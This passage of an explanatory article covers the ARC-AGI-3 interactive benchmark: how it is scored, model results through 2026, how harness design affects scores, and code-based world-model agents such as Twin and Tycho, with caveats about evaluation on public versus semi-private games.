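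$$\frac{1\times1.15+2\times1+3\times0.64+4\times0.25+5\times0}{1+2+3+4+5}=0.405,$$

or 40.5%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15. An agent that raced through the first four levels and failed the fifth could therefore score at most 66.7%.

A middling score can come from using extra actions or from leaving levels unfinished. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

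People also average below 100%, because some fail to finish and about half of those who finish a level need more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The table lists the semi-private results. ARC Prize's *standard harness* gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The first three rows date from March 2026 and the last three from December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

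| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter at all six reasoning-effort settings. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

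With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. The comparison counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason at length before each one without affecting its score. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for solving it, not for saving actions. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

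Leaked games could in principle have inflated the semi-private scores. The competition is less exposed to this problem because its entries run without internet access. The winning team, Tufa Labs, still scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics processor. Its agents tested ideas about the rules with short runs of moves and recorded which ideas they had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so it had to learn their rules during play.

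### How earlier models went wrong

To find out why scores had been so low, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of failure:

- A model noticed what an action did but could not turn this into a plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target picture. This was the most common kind of failure.
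- A model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.
- A model completed a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 moves, believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but it kept to its theory and never recovered.

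Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it.

### Does the harness belong to the system?

Some of this confusion may have come from the harness. OpenAI found that in the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move. It could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about 40 grids, while a game can take hundreds of moves.

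When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, its score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that evaluators should use the settings that people use in practice.

ARC Prize chose a minimal harness so that it could compare models under identical conditions, and argued that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help tailored to the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, then said that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The comparison in the article's title is unsound because it sets OpenAI's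 38.3% on public games against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on semi-private ones.

Astra's score of 99.9% required both a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol and a way for the model to remember its reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness alone. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, on games that were probably easier. In the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

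The adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people, since a person does not forget a plan after every move. The standard harness measures only how well a model can play when it has to rely on its own notes.

### Writing the rules as a program

Astra's notes listed positions, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand it invented for the game. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote programs that simulated the games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

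Other researchers have built harnesses that make this the main method. In the system introduced by Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, a coding agent writes a Python program with two functions. One takes a grid and an action and returns the next grid, and the other decides whether a grid completes the level. This is a world model whose rules are lines of code instead of the weights of a neural network. The system works as follows:

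1. It records every real move as a transition $(s,a,s')$.
2. It runs the program on the entire record. The program passes only if its prediction $\hat T(s,a)$ equals $s'$ in every cell of every transition.
3. If anything is wrong, the agent sees the failed cases and rewrites the rules. The harness blocks all further moves until the program passes.
4. A search inside the program looks for the shortest series of moves that leads to a winning grid.
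5. The system makes these moves in the real game, one at a time. If a grid differs from the prediction, it stops, adds the transition to the record and returns to step 2.

At the start of a game, the program's only rule is that nothing changes. In a game of coloured tiles, the first click that recolours a tile contradicts this rule, so the agent adds a rule that clicking a tile switches it between two colours.

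A program can pass the check and still be wrong. For the cart that always drove towards its dock, the rule "one square closer to the dock" would match every recording. But unlike a model that learns from fixed recordings, Twin can try a move that distinguishes between two rules.

The goal is harder to check, because the system can confirm what counts as winning only by completing a level. The harness looks for reachable grids that might represent progress, such as one in which a colour has disappeared. The agent turns the best candidate into a proposed goal, and the system tests it by reaching that grid. The first proposal was correct on 156 of the 179 levels that Twin completed.

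Skoutnev and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% by itself, 61.1% in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, and 93.3% in Twin. The last two scores are from the 25 public games, but 7.8% is the semi-private score. The matching public-set figures are:

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Public-set score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning preserved and history summarised | 38.3% |
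| Codex | 61.1% |
| Twin | 93.3% |

The step from Codex to Twin added the program, the checks and the planning together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Twin also required a great deal of computation, processing an average of about 224,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every move in the real game.

### Testing the program on moves nobody made

A program could pass the replay check by memorising every recorded transition. To test for this, Skoutnev and colleagues returned to grids that Twin had visited, tried actions it had never taken there, and compared the results with the predictions of each game's final program. The programs predicted every cell of the next grid correctly for 70.1% of these 20,790 untried actions.

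As in AnyGoal, these were mostly new combinations of familiar states and actions. A program that had only memorised its record would have no rule for them. But some moves probably change nothing, and even the starting rule would get those right, so its score would be a useful baseline. Results ranged from 9.9% to 98.8% across games.

Learning accurate rules did not guarantee success. In one of the two games that Twin failed to finish, its program predicted 92.3% of moves correctly, but the agent could not work out the goal of the sixth level. In the other, a hidden countdown limited how much the agent could experiment. Twin scored 32.7% in that game, while Codex scored 44.8% by trial and error.

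*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether an agent should always keep its program accurate. With Claude Opus 4.8, the best of four approaches scored 88.49% on the public games. It let the agent decide when to ask a second agent to build or repair the program. Repairing the program automatically whenever it failed a check produced much more accurate predictions but a lower score, 83.07%. Each approach was run only once, so chance could explain the difference in score, but the better predictions did not bring a large gain in play.

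Tycho's programs can also store information that the current grid does not show, while Twin's predict from the current grid alone. One game has a bar of 64 cells that shrinks as the player uses up a hidden allowance of $M$ moves. After $n$ moves, its length is $64(M-n)/M$, rounded to a whole number. If the bar shows 63 cells after the first move, $M$ could be anything from 43 to 127. If it then shows 61 after the second, $M$ must be between 43 and 51. Several programs still fit the record at that point, but they predict that the game will end after different numbers of moves.

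Tycho scored 100% on the public games with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Lehmann and colleagues later repeated the comparison with four newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. All four averaged at least 98.68% under every approach, even without a dedicated world model. Writing one still reduced the number of actions the GPT-6.2 models took. The cost of a perfect score on the public games fell from $2,986 to about $31 in less than four months.

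Scores on the public games are weaker evidence of generalisation than semi-private scores, because anyone designing a harness can play the public games first. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended in February 2026, before the games appeared, but newer models' training data may include them. Some public scores also benefit from repeated attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80% and kept the better result. If two models each solved 60% of games independently, taking the better result for each game would give 84%.

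### Fixed rules and exact checks

Astra's semi-private result is strong evidence that a model can learn new rules quickly within a narrow format. ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It notes that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

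Determinism matters especially for systems such as Twin because, when the same action in the same state always has the same result, one wrong cell is enough to refute a rule. When a robot pushes a block across an oiled table, however, the distance it slides varies from push to push and the camera images contain noise. Skoutnev and colleagues acknowledge that with continuous observations, every check would become an approximate comparison that requires deciding how large an error to accept.
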